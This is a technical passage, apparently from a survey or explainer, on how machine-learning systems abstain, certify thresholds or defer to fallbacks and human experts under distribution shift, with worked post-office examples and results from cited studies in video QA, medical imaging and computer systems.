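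Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested a fixed confidence threshold. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and gave a confidence score for each answer. It first received up to 18 frames from each video, then only 6. Both times, the system accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.71.

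| Frames shown | Success | Fallback | Error | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 | 173 | 109 | 18 | 9.4% |
| 6 | 146 | 139 | 15 | 9.3% |

Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reliably show when it lacks evidence. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 even after removing two thirds of the frames. A second confidence measure, computed from the probabilities the model gave to the five answer letters, rose on average from 0.870 to 0.876. One question depended on seeing how a brown dog held down a white one. The model answered it correctly with a confidence of 1.00 when given 18 frames, and incorrectly with a confidence of 0.70, just below the threshold, when given 6.

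The table supports the milder conclusion that the model degraded gracefully, since it had 27 fewer successes but also 3 fewer errors. Confidence should not fall by two thirds just because the number of frames does. Without the threshold, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so most of the questions evidently did not need the missing frames.

Another test supports Ortiz's conclusion better. When the model was given frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, but its average confidence, computed from the letter probabilities, fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 5 points to almost 9. The results for the second half were similar.

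### Conformal risk control

The guarantee in the previous section requires new cases to come from the same source as the *calibration cases*, the labelled cases used to choose the threshold. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2024, relies on a closely related assumption called *exchangeability*. It means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely, so the new case can't differ systematically from the others.

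Suppose the post office has *n* calibration envelopes and wants the reader to misdirect at most a share *α* of its post. It chooses the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong answers *k* satisfies

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 999 envelopes and a target of 2%, *k* can be at most 19. The new envelope brings the total to 1,000. The lowest threshold at which at most 20 of these get wrong answers doesn't depend on which envelope is new. Under exchangeability, the new envelope is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so at that threshold its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 2%. The threshold the post office chose is at least as high, because at most 19 errors among the 999 means at most 20 among the 1,000. Raising a threshold can only remove wrong answers, so the 2% limit also holds at the post office's threshold.

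The method limits the error rate *E* rather than selective risk. The same proof would not work for selective risk, which can rise with the threshold, as the ten readings in the previous section showed.

December post breaks exchangeability, because anyone could pick out the new envelopes by their handwriting. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, measured how often thresholds fail in such conditions. They used two small language models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a customer's message to the right department. They calibrated each model's thresholds on cases from familiar tasks and two practice shifts. The thresholds were meant to keep selective risk below 10%, with a statistical safety margin. They then tested three training runs of each model on nine other shifts, for a total of 27 tests per model.

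| Score and threshold | Smaller model: coverage | Smaller model: tests above 10% risk | Larger model: coverage | Larger model: tests above 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 43% | 15 | 56% | 5 |
| Learned score | 38% | 5 | 56% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33% | 4 | 60% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, strictest threshold | 33% | 3 | 53% | 2 |

The learned score predicts errors from several signals, including the number of options. Including that number may explain its advantage, because a probability of 0.6 means something different with 4 options than with 77. The full system adds further signals and estimates which conditions an input comes from to choose a suitable threshold, but these additions improved results only a little. The rule in the last row applies the stricter of two thresholds everywhere, one set on the familiar tasks and one on the practice shifts. Saeed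 and colleagues noticed its good results only afterwards, so it needs a fresh test.

On two of the shifts, no threshold could have helped the smaller model much. Even among its most confident 5% of answers, between 30 and 60% were wrong. In a separate test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, so any answer would be wrong. The full system abstained on only about 40% of these cases.

### Reweighting the old cases

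If the post office knows how the mix of its post has changed, it can correct its old records. It gives each calibration envelope a weight, called the *density ratio*:

*w* = share of such envelopes in the new post / share in the old post.

In the December example, *w* is 20/80 = 1/4 for printed envelopes and 80/20 = 4 for handwritten ones. The weighted number of errors is 4 × 1/4 + 12 × 4 = 49, and the weighted number of answers is 700 × 1/4 + 100 × 4 = 575. The estimated selective risk is 49/575, or 8.5%, which matches the December column although nobody has labelled a December envelope. The post office can repeat the calculation at higher thresholds until the estimated risk is low enough. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds the same correction into conformal methods.

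The correction assumes covariate shift, so the reader must be as accurate on each kind of envelope as it was before. Every kind must also appear in the old post. The old share of Thai envelopes is zero, so their weight is undefined. Large weights also make the estimate less precise, because it depends on fewer cases. The standard formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², shows that the 1,000 weighted envelopes give an estimate about as precise as 308 unweighted ones would.

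### Certifying a threshold or refusing to

In practice the post office has to estimate the weights, and it also wants the reader to handle enough of the mail to be useful. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for an operator who demands a selective risk of at most *α* and a coverage of at least *β* after the shift. It assumes covariate shift and a known bound *B* on the density ratio, so no kind of input becomes more than *B* times as common. The procedure either certifies a threshold that meets both demands or refuses to certify any. Such a refusal applies to the whole system, unlike abstention on a single case.

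1. Before looking at the data, fix a list of thresholds and divide the possible inputs into cells, such as printed and handwritten envelopes.
2. Estimate the weight of each cell from part of the old data and part of the new, unlabelled inputs, and cap it at *B*.
3. For each threshold, use the remaining old data to estimate the average of *wS*(*L* − *α*), where *S* is 1 if the model answers and 0 otherwise, and *L* is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The true average is negative exactly when selective risk is below *α*. The threshold passes if a high-confidence upper limit on the average is negative by more than a margin that allows for errors in the weights.
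4. Use the remaining new inputs to check that coverage is at least *β*, again with a safety margin. This needs no labels.
5. Certify the threshold with the highest guaranteed coverage among those that pass both tests. If none does, refuse.

If *α* is 10%, the average in step 3 for the December post is (49 − 0.1 × 575) / 1,000 = −0.0085, so the threshold can pass with enough data. If *α* is 5%, the average is about +0.020, and more data will not help it pass.

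The division into cells is a strong assumption, because the weight has to be the same throughout each cell. If December's handwriting is also messier than the handwriting in the old post, the certificate can be wrong without any warning. Liu and colleagues simulated a shift of this kind, and the procedure certified thresholds that broke the limits. They also prove that the bound *B* is not enough on its own. Without a further assumption about the weights, in some cases a threshold meets both demands by a clear margin but no valid procedure can reliably certify it, however much data it has. The shift might favour exactly the envelopes that the reader misreads, in a pattern too fine for the sample to reveal.

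They tested the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each. The last column shows the number of settings in which a method issued invalid certificates significantly more often than the allowed 5%.

| Method | Settings in which it ever certified | Settings with too many invalid certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or refuse, true weights known | 583 | 0 |
| Certify or refuse, weights estimated | 8 | 0 |
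| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates without safety margins | 1,024 | 662 |

Weighted conformal prediction fails here because its guarantee doesn't apply to selective risk or minimum coverage. Estimating the weights safely takes many cases. In one setting, the version given the true weights needed 16,384 cases to certify every time, while the version that estimated them needed 1,048,576. The number of labelled cases required also rises steeply as the coverage the operator demands approaches the most the model can safely give, roughly quadrupling each time the gap halves.

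Liu and colleagues then tried it on real data, moving from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. They required a model to answer at least 60% of the questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The procedure certified neither model in any of the 2,000 runs, half with Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Based on the labels, which they examined afterwards, this seems to have been correct. With 10% of answers wrong, Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. The method without safety margins certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of the answers it let through were wrong.

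### Labels from the new conditions

An operator who can label some current inputs needs to assume much less about the shift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that regularly has people label a random sample of recent inputs. It uses the labels to compute an upper limit on the model's recent error rate. If the limit is above the target, the system stops giving unverified answers and hands cases over. It can then retrain the model or restore an earlier version.

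Suppose the clerk checks 300 envelopes chosen at random from this week's post and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The limit that Lamaakal and colleagues use must be somewhat looser to stay valid however often the system checks. The limit holds for any kind of shift, even a redrawing of the districts, because the labels come from the new conditions. But it describes the recent past, so if a sack of Thai post arrives just after a check, the reader will sort it at the old threshold until the next sample comes back.

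SHIFT-JEV also uses new labels to update the model itself. When a labelled batch arrives, it trains the model on the new cases together with some old ones, to preserve its accuracy on earlier tasks. It then compares the updated and previous models on 80 further cases. It keeps the update only if the improvement is statistically convincing and accuracy on old cases falls by no more than 5 points. Finally, it uses another 160 cases to set a threshold for the new conditions.

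In one test, the smaller model had to match bank customers' messages to 77 possible requests. An update with 300 labelled messages raised its accuracy from 18% to 47%, but with only 75 messages, SHIFT-JEV rejected the update. The check on improvement can be too strict. In all three runs of the larger model, it rejected an update for sorting financial news because 80 cases were too few to confirm gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points.

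Setting new thresholds was less successful. After the smaller model went through several batches, its thresholds were meant to keep selective risk below 10%. It answered 44.5% of requests in a general assistant task, and 4.5% of those answers were wrong. It still abstained on every bank message. On financial news, it answered 1.2% of cases, and 40% of those answers were wrong. On its original tasks, 11.6% of its answers were wrong. Saeed and colleagues conclude that thresholds based on 160 cases are fragile.

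The study also tested ways to detect label shift, a change in how often each answer is correct. Alarms based on confidence or on unusual inputs caught at most 1% of these shifts, because each input still looked normal. An alarm that compared how often the model chose each option with the usual frequencies caught at least 95% of severe shifts, after about 36 cases and without any labels.

### Arbitrary inputs

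Some guarantees are impossible without new labels or a limit on the shift. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend a 2022 paper in which they proved that novelty detection is not learnable in general. In their setting, a learner sees only familiar, labelled examples, then must classify familiar inputs and flag novel ones. Novelty detection is learnable if, with more examples, the learner gets arbitrarily close to the best rule available to it, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every combination of familiar and novel inputs under consideration.

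When familiar and novel inputs overlap, no learner can guarantee a good abstention rule from the training data alone. Suppose a postcode reader has trained only on digits, and some of the new post contains the letter O, written exactly like a zero. The best rule reads every round shape as a zero if such letters are rare, but flags every round shape as novel if they are common. The training data are identical in both cases, so the learner will behave the same way in both and must do badly in at least one.

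Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap between familiar and novel inputs, detectors built from fully connected networks can learn to detect novelty only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They do find favourable cases, such as when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary from one problem to another, which makes several of the impossible cases possible. This weaker guarantee is less useful to an operator, who may not know which problem they face and so cannot tell when they have enough examples.

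In three other lines of work, the learner gets extra information and only has to avoid wrong answers, which it can do without identifying every novel input.

In "knows what it knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know", in which case it receives the label. With high probability, every answer it gives is accurate, and it outputs "I don't know" no more than a fixed number of times.

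Suppose parcels above some weight cost extra, and the learner knows that the cut-off is one of 1,000 whole numbers of grams. It answers when all the cut-offs still possible give the same answer, and otherwise asks for the label. Each label rules out at least one cut-off, so it asks at most 999 times. This method requires a list of candidate rules that includes the true one, and the limit can be too high to be useful. If the cut-off can be any number at all, there is no limit, because an adversary can keep sending parcels ever closer to it. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that even rules as simple as an interval on a line are impossible to learn in this setting.

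Goldwasser and colleagues instead let the learner see a whole batch of unlabelled new inputs before it answers any of them. The inputs can be anything, but the rule that determines the right answers must stay the same and belong to a known class of rules. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a rule *h* on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for another rule that agrees with *h* on almost all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs still accepted.
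3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and search again until no such rule remains.

The true rule is in the class and agrees with *h* on almost all the training inputs. If *h* were wrong about many accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would continue. So when the search ends, *h* is wrong about at most a few accepted inputs.

With high probability, the share of ordinary inputs that Rejectron rejects plus the share of new inputs it gets wrong is at most about √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of examples and *d* measures the complexity of the class. For intervals *d* is 2, so with 10,000 examples the bound is about 1.4%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without a shift, it would be *d*/*n*, or 0.02%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable.

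The learner may, however, reject most of the new inputs. The guarantee only limits their rejection rate to the rate for ordinary inputs plus the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if the old and new inputs have the same distribution and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. The learner also has to wait for the whole batch. Otherwise, an adversary who finds one envelope that the reader misreads could post a thousand copies, and each would look ordinary because the repetition is visible only in the batch. In an experiment with handwritten letters, a related algorithm trained on lower-case letters was highly accurate on the inputs it accepted. Most of the inputs it rejected were capitals or repeated copies of letters it misread.

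Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, get faster algorithms by accepting or rejecting the whole batch of new inputs. If their algorithm accepts, then with high probability its rule has a low error rate on the new inputs, whatever those inputs are. The algorithm is guaranteed to accept, with high probability, only when the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, so it may reject a batch after a harmless shift and send every envelope to the clerk.

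One of the tests by Klivans and colleagues applies to rules that add up weighted features and answer yes if the total is positive. The training examples narrow the weights to a small range, and the test counts the new inputs on which rules in that range disagree. If there are few such inputs, any rule in the range will do, even if the inputs have changed a lot in other ways. The fast algorithms require the training inputs to follow a known, regular distribution such as a bell curve. For some broader classes of rules, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such algorithm must be much slower than ordinary learning.

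They also extend the guarantee to cases where no rule fits both the old and the new data. The error rate can then be as high as a constant multiple of *λ*, the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new data for any single rule in the class. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on *λ* is unavoidable. If the post office redraws its districts, *λ* may be large, and the post office can't determine this from unlabelled envelopes.

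## What should take over when the model steps back?

An abstention rule determines when to stop relying on a model, but the envelope still has to be sorted. The post office could accept a less specific reading, go back to an older sorting method or hand the envelope to a clerk. Each option has drawbacks and produces its own mistakes, so the final error rate depends on the replacement as well as the threshold.

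### A fallback prediction

Sometimes a blank answer is no use. Software that loads vans needs a weight for every parcel, including parcels unlike any in its training data. Many networks drift towards the average training answer on such inputs, without any warning. TrustMix, which Ziomek and colleagues released in November 2026, makes this drift deliberate and states how uncertain the result is. It works on top of a finished model, in three steps:

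1. Measure how unusual the input is. The signal *D* is the Mahalanobis distance between the input's features and the average features of the training data. In deeper networks, *D* is the average of the distances at several layers.
2. Convert the distance into a trust weight, *T* = 1 / (1 + *e*^*g*(*D*)), where *g* is a very small network with only positive weights. With positive weights, a larger *D* can never lower *g*, so trust can never rise with distance, and it approaches 0 far from the data.
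3. Mix two probability distributions: *p* = *T* · *p*_model + (1 − *T*) · *p*_fallback. For a model that predicts a number, the default fallback is a bell curve with the average and spread of the model's predictions on its training data.

Suppose the model puts a strange parcel at 10 kg with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the fallback is 2 kg with a standard deviation of 2 kg. If *T* is 0.5, the mixture's average is 6 kg. Its variance is

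*T* · 1² + (1 − *T*) · 2² + *T*(1 − *T*) · (10 − 2)² = 0.5 + 2 + 16 = 18.5,

which is a standard deviation of 4.3 kg. Most of this comes from the last term, the disagreement between the two predictions. When *T* falls to 0.1, the average is 2.8 kg and the standard deviation 3.1 kg. For classifiers, Ziomek and colleagues mix the raw scores, because mixing the probabilities gave much worse results on familiar images.

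Fitting *g* requires only familiar cases that the model did not see in training. The fit minimises the average of −log *p*(right answer), which is high when the model gives that answer little probability. Familiar cases can teach a system how to treat unfamiliar ones because some ordinary parcels are stranger than others, and the errors on the strangest show how quickly trust should fall. When Ziomek and colleagues deleted the most distant cases before fitting, performance under shift usually fell much more than when they deleted the same number at random.

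The table gives the loss on shifted data for four regression models. Lower is better, and the loss can be negative. The two middle columns show alternative corrections to the model's stated uncertainty. One widens it as *D* grows, and the other uses Monte Carlo dropout and rescales it by a constant.

| Shifted data | Original model | Margin widened with distance | Dropout, margin rescaled | TrustMix |
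|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pictures of faces | 8.36 | 2.12 | 7.29 | 1.57 |
| Weather at new stations and dates | 1.64 | 2.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Ship engines in unusual conditions | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Yelp reviews, after training on Amazon reviews | 1.72 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

A fall from 8.36 to 1.57 means the true value typically received almost 900 times as much probability density. Widening the margin with distance, without changing the prediction, produces over 90% of that fall, so the fallback value itself adds fairly little on the faces. The case for TrustMix is that it matched or beat the better rival on all four tasks, while each rival did badly on at least one.

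Results for classifiers are mixed. On heavily corrupted photographs from 100 classes, TrustMix cut the calibration error from 29 to 19 points. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, a transformer's calibration error was already below 3 points and stayed there with TrustMix, while temperature scaling, fitted on the same familiar data, raised it to 10. But the loss on those photographs was 3.28 with TrustMix and 3.25 without, so TrustMix did not raise the probability given to the right class.

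This approach depends on whether distance predicts error. The rank correlation between *D* and the original model's loss was positive on every task, but it ranged from 0.49 on the faces to 0.08 on the ship engines, where distance hardly separates good predictions from bad ones. TrustMix still reduced the loss there, but it reduced it even more on familiar engine data, which suggests that much of the gain came from a general correction of the margins.

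The fallback can also be wrong. Ziomek and colleagues simulated a quantity that tends to shrink away from the training data, so the default fallback was too wide. Its loss was 0.71, compared with 0.66 when they supplied the correct fallback and 11.29 for the original model. This mildly wrong fallback raised the loss only slightly, but a badly wrong one can raise it far more. Suppose the strange parcels are machine parts that weigh 30 kg, and the model predicts 25 kg with a standard deviation of 3 kg. Its loss is about 3.4. The fallback of 2 kg, with a standard deviation of 2 kg, is 14 standard deviations from the truth and has a loss of about 100. Only someone who knows what strange parcels tend to be like can prevent this. A wide margin makes the van safer only if somebody responds to it, for example by weighing the parcel.

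### A coarser answer

A classifier can also fall back on a less specific answer. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a brain scan for which a classifier assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant tumours. An ordinary selector would reject the scan, although the three probabilities add up to a 99% chance that the tumour is malignant, which is what the doctor most urgently needs to know.

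The method arranges the classes in a tree, with golden retrievers under dogs and dogs under mammals. After calibrating the probabilities, it starts at the most likely class and climbs only as far as needed to meet a probability threshold. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the classes inside it. The top group contains every class, so reaching it amounts to abstaining. Raising the threshold can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, because any group above a correct answer also contains the true class.

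A vague answer deserves less credit than a precise one, so Goren and colleagues redefine coverage. An answer that narrows *N* classes down to *n* scores

1 − log *n* / log *N*.

In a town with 1,000 streets, naming the street scores 1, naming a district of 10 streets scores 2/3, and naming only the town scores 0. One transformer got 13% of ImageNet photographs wrong when it always had to name the exact class. With a threshold of 0.77, it got 4% wrong at an average coverage of 0.8.

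*A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) uses separate classifiers for the coarse and the fine labels. The coarse classifier's answer stands unless its confidence is low and the fine classifier's is high, in which case the fine label determines the coarse one.

Coarser answers have an advantage over abstention when inputs are novel, because a model can still correctly label a dog whose breed was missing from the training data. But they don't help when the model is overconfident. A postcode reader that is 98% confident that a Thai character is a 7 will output 7 instead of falling back to a coarser answer. The next stage must also be able to use the coarser answer. A letter marked only with the town can go to a local office that finishes the sorting, but not straight to a postman.

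### Conventional methods in computer systems

Data centres now use learned models for jobs that fixed rules and simulators used to do, and the older methods make natural fallbacks. In *When Machine Learning Isn’t Sure*, Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026) tested these fallbacks on three jobs that allow very different amounts of time for a decision.

The first job is server design at Google, where engineers want to predict how much memory traffic a planned server will carry. Six ordinary models had average errors of 7 to 9% on the four server types in their training data, but 56 to 94% on a fifth type, called Amber. A Bayesian network also had a large error on Amber, 48%, but its stated uncertainty rose from 1.2 to 15.6 gigabytes per second. The uncertainty doesn't rise this much for every new server type. When the researchers trained the network on only two types, it stayed fairly accurate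 on two of the three new ones, and its uncertainty there stayed below 4. When the uncertainty is high, the engineer can run a detailed simulation, which takes hours, or drop the design.

The second job is to divide processor time among the parts of a social network's software once a second. A learned manager called Sinan almost always met its response-time target with up to 150 users, the range it was trained on, but missed it more than 22% of the time with 450. Requests would pile up if the manager did nothing, so Gohil and colleagues revert to a simple rule that adds processor time when the processors are busy and removes it when they are idle. The rule runs alongside the model, so its answer is ready when needed. Switching to it whenever a conformal interval was too wide reduced missed targets by 2 to 11%, with similar processor use. A more cautious rule, applied all the time, missed the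 fewest targets but used up to three times as much processor time.

In the third job, a model predicts whether a storage drive will be slow to respond, so that the system can send the request to another drive. If a request looks unusual, the system sends it to both drives and uses whichever reply comes first. A Bayesian network takes 238 microseconds to decide whether a request is unusual, which is longer than a typical request takes, but a simple distance check takes 7. Sending only 5% of requests to both drives cut the 99.9th percentile of response times by 56%.

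A slow, resource-intensive fallback should therefore run only when the monitor triggers it, while one that needs few resources can run all the time if the decision is urgent. In either case, the fallback performs worse than the model on familiar inputs or takes more time or resources, since otherwise nobody would need the model.

### Deferring to whoever is likelier to be right

Chow's rule charges a fixed price *c* for handing over an envelope and ignores the clerk's mistakes. Suppose instead that the clerk reads envelope *x* correctly with probability *q*(*x*), and the machine with probability *p*(*x*). An error still costs 1, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*(*x*) if the machine answers and 1 − *q*(*x*) + *c* if the clerk does, so the machine should defer when

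*q*(*x*) − *c* > *p*(*x*).

If the clerk is always right, *q* is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. Suppose *c* is 0.05. On a smudged English address, the machine has a 70% chance of being right and the clerk 95%, so the clerk gets the envelope. On a Thai address, the machine has a 1% chance and a clerk who knows no Thai has 3%. That difference is smaller than *c*, so the rule leaves the envelope with the machine, which will almost certainly misdirect it. When both options are this bad, the post office needs a third option, such as a colleague who reads Thai.

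Madras and colleagues proposed training a system to make this comparison in 2018, under the name *learning to defer*. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard training method, which Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020. The classifier gets one extra output, "defer", alongside its *K* classes, and softmax turns all *K* + 1 scores into shares *s*. For a training example with right answer *y*, the loss is

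−log *s*(*y*) − [expert right] · log *s*(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert answered this example correctly and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many similar inputs, the loss is lowest when class *y* has the share *P*(*y*)/(1 + *q*) and "defer" has the share *q*/(1 + *q*), where *P*(*y*) is the true probability of class *y*. "Defer" then has the largest share exactly when *q* exceeds the probability of the likeliest class, which is the rule above with *c* = 0. For a stroke that is a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4, and a clerk who is right 90% of the time, the shares are 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47, so the machine defers.

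This training needs the expert's answers to a set of past cases, and the rule it produces reflects how well the machine and the expert did on them. If the inputs shift, the estimate of either one's accuracy can be wrong. An overconfident machine, for example, will keep envelopes instead of passing them to the clerk, who would have read them easily.

A model may also have several experts to choose from. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a system that learns as it goes which of three groups of human annotators to consult about a photograph. With added noise, each group was right about 44% of the time overall. When the classifier's confidence was below 0.5, the experts the system chose were right substantially more often than experts picked at random.

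The expert can be another model. In a *cascade*, a small, cheap model processes every case and passes those where its confidence is low to a larger model, which may pass the hardest to a person. The same rule applies at each step, where *q* is the larger model's accuracy and *c* is its extra cost. Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per case and the large one costs 20. If the small model answers 70% of cases with a 2% error rate, and the large one answers the rest with a 10% error rate, the average cost per case is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units and the overall error rate is 4.4%.

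If distribution shift leaves a cascade's small model able to answer only 20% of the new cases, the average cost rises to 17 units. The large model may also fail on the inputs the small model can't answer, especially if it learned from similar data. *Humanity's First Exam* included a question that most of the models got wrong, and passing it from one model to another would rarely have helped.

### Deferral in medical imaging

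*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that applies deferral to medical scans. CoDoC is designed to work with commercial diagnostic models that hospitals can't modify, so it uses only the model's confidence score. From past cases with this score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, it estimates how often the model and the clinician are right at each score. It smooths the estimates so that a few odd cases don't dominate, then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. A setting controls how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm.

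The table gives sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that a method catches) followed by specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears).

| Test | Clinicians | Diagnostic model | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, UK | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| Breast screening, US hospital | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, Bangladesh, one of five commercial models | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |

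The UK test covered 25,856 women. Two readers normally examine each scan there, and a third sometimes settles disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC cut false alarms by 25% and readers' work by 66%, from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7, while finding as many cancers. The specificities in the table imply that false alarms fell by only about 20%. The US result is based on only about 30 cancers.

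For two of the five tuberculosis models, CoDoC brought no significant improvement. Dvijotham and colleagues then gave a more flexible version an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases, but it barely improved on the model alone. The radiologists were not much more reliable than these two models at any level of confidence, so deferring to them based on confidence could not have helped much. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it sets up a deferral system.

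CoDoC was also tested under distribution shift, using the UK test's diagnostic model at a US screening centre that was new to it. The model's accuracy fell, but CoDoC still caught 6.9 percentage points more cancers than the centre's readers at a similar specificity, with 55% fewer human readings. However, this version of CoDoC had used 8,783 labelled cases from the new centre to learn when to defer. The test therefore shows that a deferral rule can adapt easily once labels are available, but not how well the old rule would have worked at the new centre without them.

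All these results come from old records. Dvijotham and colleagues combined the model's scores with clinicians' past opinions, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The calculation assumes that a clinician who receives a deferred case will judge it as they would have without AI.

### How people handle deferred cases

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided how to treat patients with acute breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. For the diagnoses on which the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone, but only 50% of the time when they saw the AI's mostly wrong predictions.

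A second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working alone did. This was particularly true of those in the group who had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the disease was absent, although each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients. A deferral that looks neutral in a simulation can therefore change which errors people make.

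The wording of the message matters too. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether there was an animal in wildlife-camera photographs on which an AI had deferred. People were most accurate when the message told them that the AI had deferred but not what it had guessed.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it, help explain why the guess does harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40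 were wrong, so the effect may not be the same size in a hospital.

Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. False alarms from an AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The study had only nine readers, too few to establish how much experience helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8% among all participants and by 9.6% among students. In all three experiments, people saw the machine's wrong answer next to the case. The wildlife experiment suggests that a deferral system should avoid this by showing people the case without the machine's answer.

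The expert's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They therefore replace *q*(*x*) with *qₜ*(*x*), the expert's chance of being right at time *t*. Their system estimates this from the usual pattern of the working day and from whether the expert's recent answers were correct. They tested it on small photographs with simulated experts, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. Overall accuracy was higher than with ordinary learning to defer, rising from 90.4 to 93.7%, 91.5 to 93.7% and 93.9 to 94.8%. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

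This system learns about the expert only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the expert is tired, it can't detect when they recover, so Mou and colleagues suggest still sending an occasional case to check. They also assume that the inputs don't shift. In practice, input shift and fatigue can occur together, because a shift that lowers the system's confidence sends more work to the expert, who then tires sooner.

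If the first section's Reader A receives 1,000 envelopes a day, the number sent to the clerk rises from 40 to 650 when the foreign mail arrives. A clerk with time for 200 should get the 200 with the largest *q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*), which has the same effect as raising *c* until only 200 envelopes qualify. Bondi and colleagues set a similar limit by choosing the range of scores on which to defer so that it maximised accuracy on past photographs while deferring on about 1% of them. But that range doesn't keep the share at 1% after a shift, so the post office would have to adjust *c* as the tray fills.

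That still leaves 450 envelopes a day that the machine can't handle reliably and the clerk has no time for. They can wait until the post office finds more clerks, but a robot arm in mid-swing needs a fallback that works immediately and without human help.

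## How do fallback controllers keep a robot safe?

A postcode reader can safely abstain by leaving an envelope in the tray, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving even if its controller outputs nothing. A moving machine therefore needs a fallback controller, a second program that can steer it to safety. This program has to take over while there is still time to reach safety.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count a state as safe only if the machine's controller can avoid a crash from then on. Their example of an unsafe state is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can stop from crashing. The states from which a fallback controller can avoid any later crash are its *recoverable set*.

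### The Simplex architecture

A common design for handing control to a fallback controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

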